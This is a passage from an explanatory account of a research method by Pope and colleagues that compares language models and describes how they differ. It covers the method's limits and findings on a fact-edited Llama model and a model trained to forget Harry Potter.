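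A description may also pass because of just one of its parts. The method rewards anything that helps tell the models apart, so its descriptions often combine several differences in tone and content. Pope and colleagues caution that passing does not show that every clause is accurate or explain why the models differ. Testing each claim in a description separately would show which ones contribute.

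Some findings on real modifications are specific enough to suggest a cause. After researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, it tended to drift into politics related to Belarus, Albania or the USSR. One edit had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to a question about where someone lived. A standard test based only on the model's "yes" or "no" showed almost no change.

The number of findings depends on the judge and the prompts as well as on the models. For the edited Llama model, an average of 29.3 descriptions per set of prompts passed when a Qwen model was the judge, but only 14.0 passed when a Gemini model was. For a model that developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, no descriptions passed with prompts about personality and values, while about ten of 50 passed with unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because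 it samples typical answers. Holding out some prompts does not help if none of the prompts contains the trigger for a failure.
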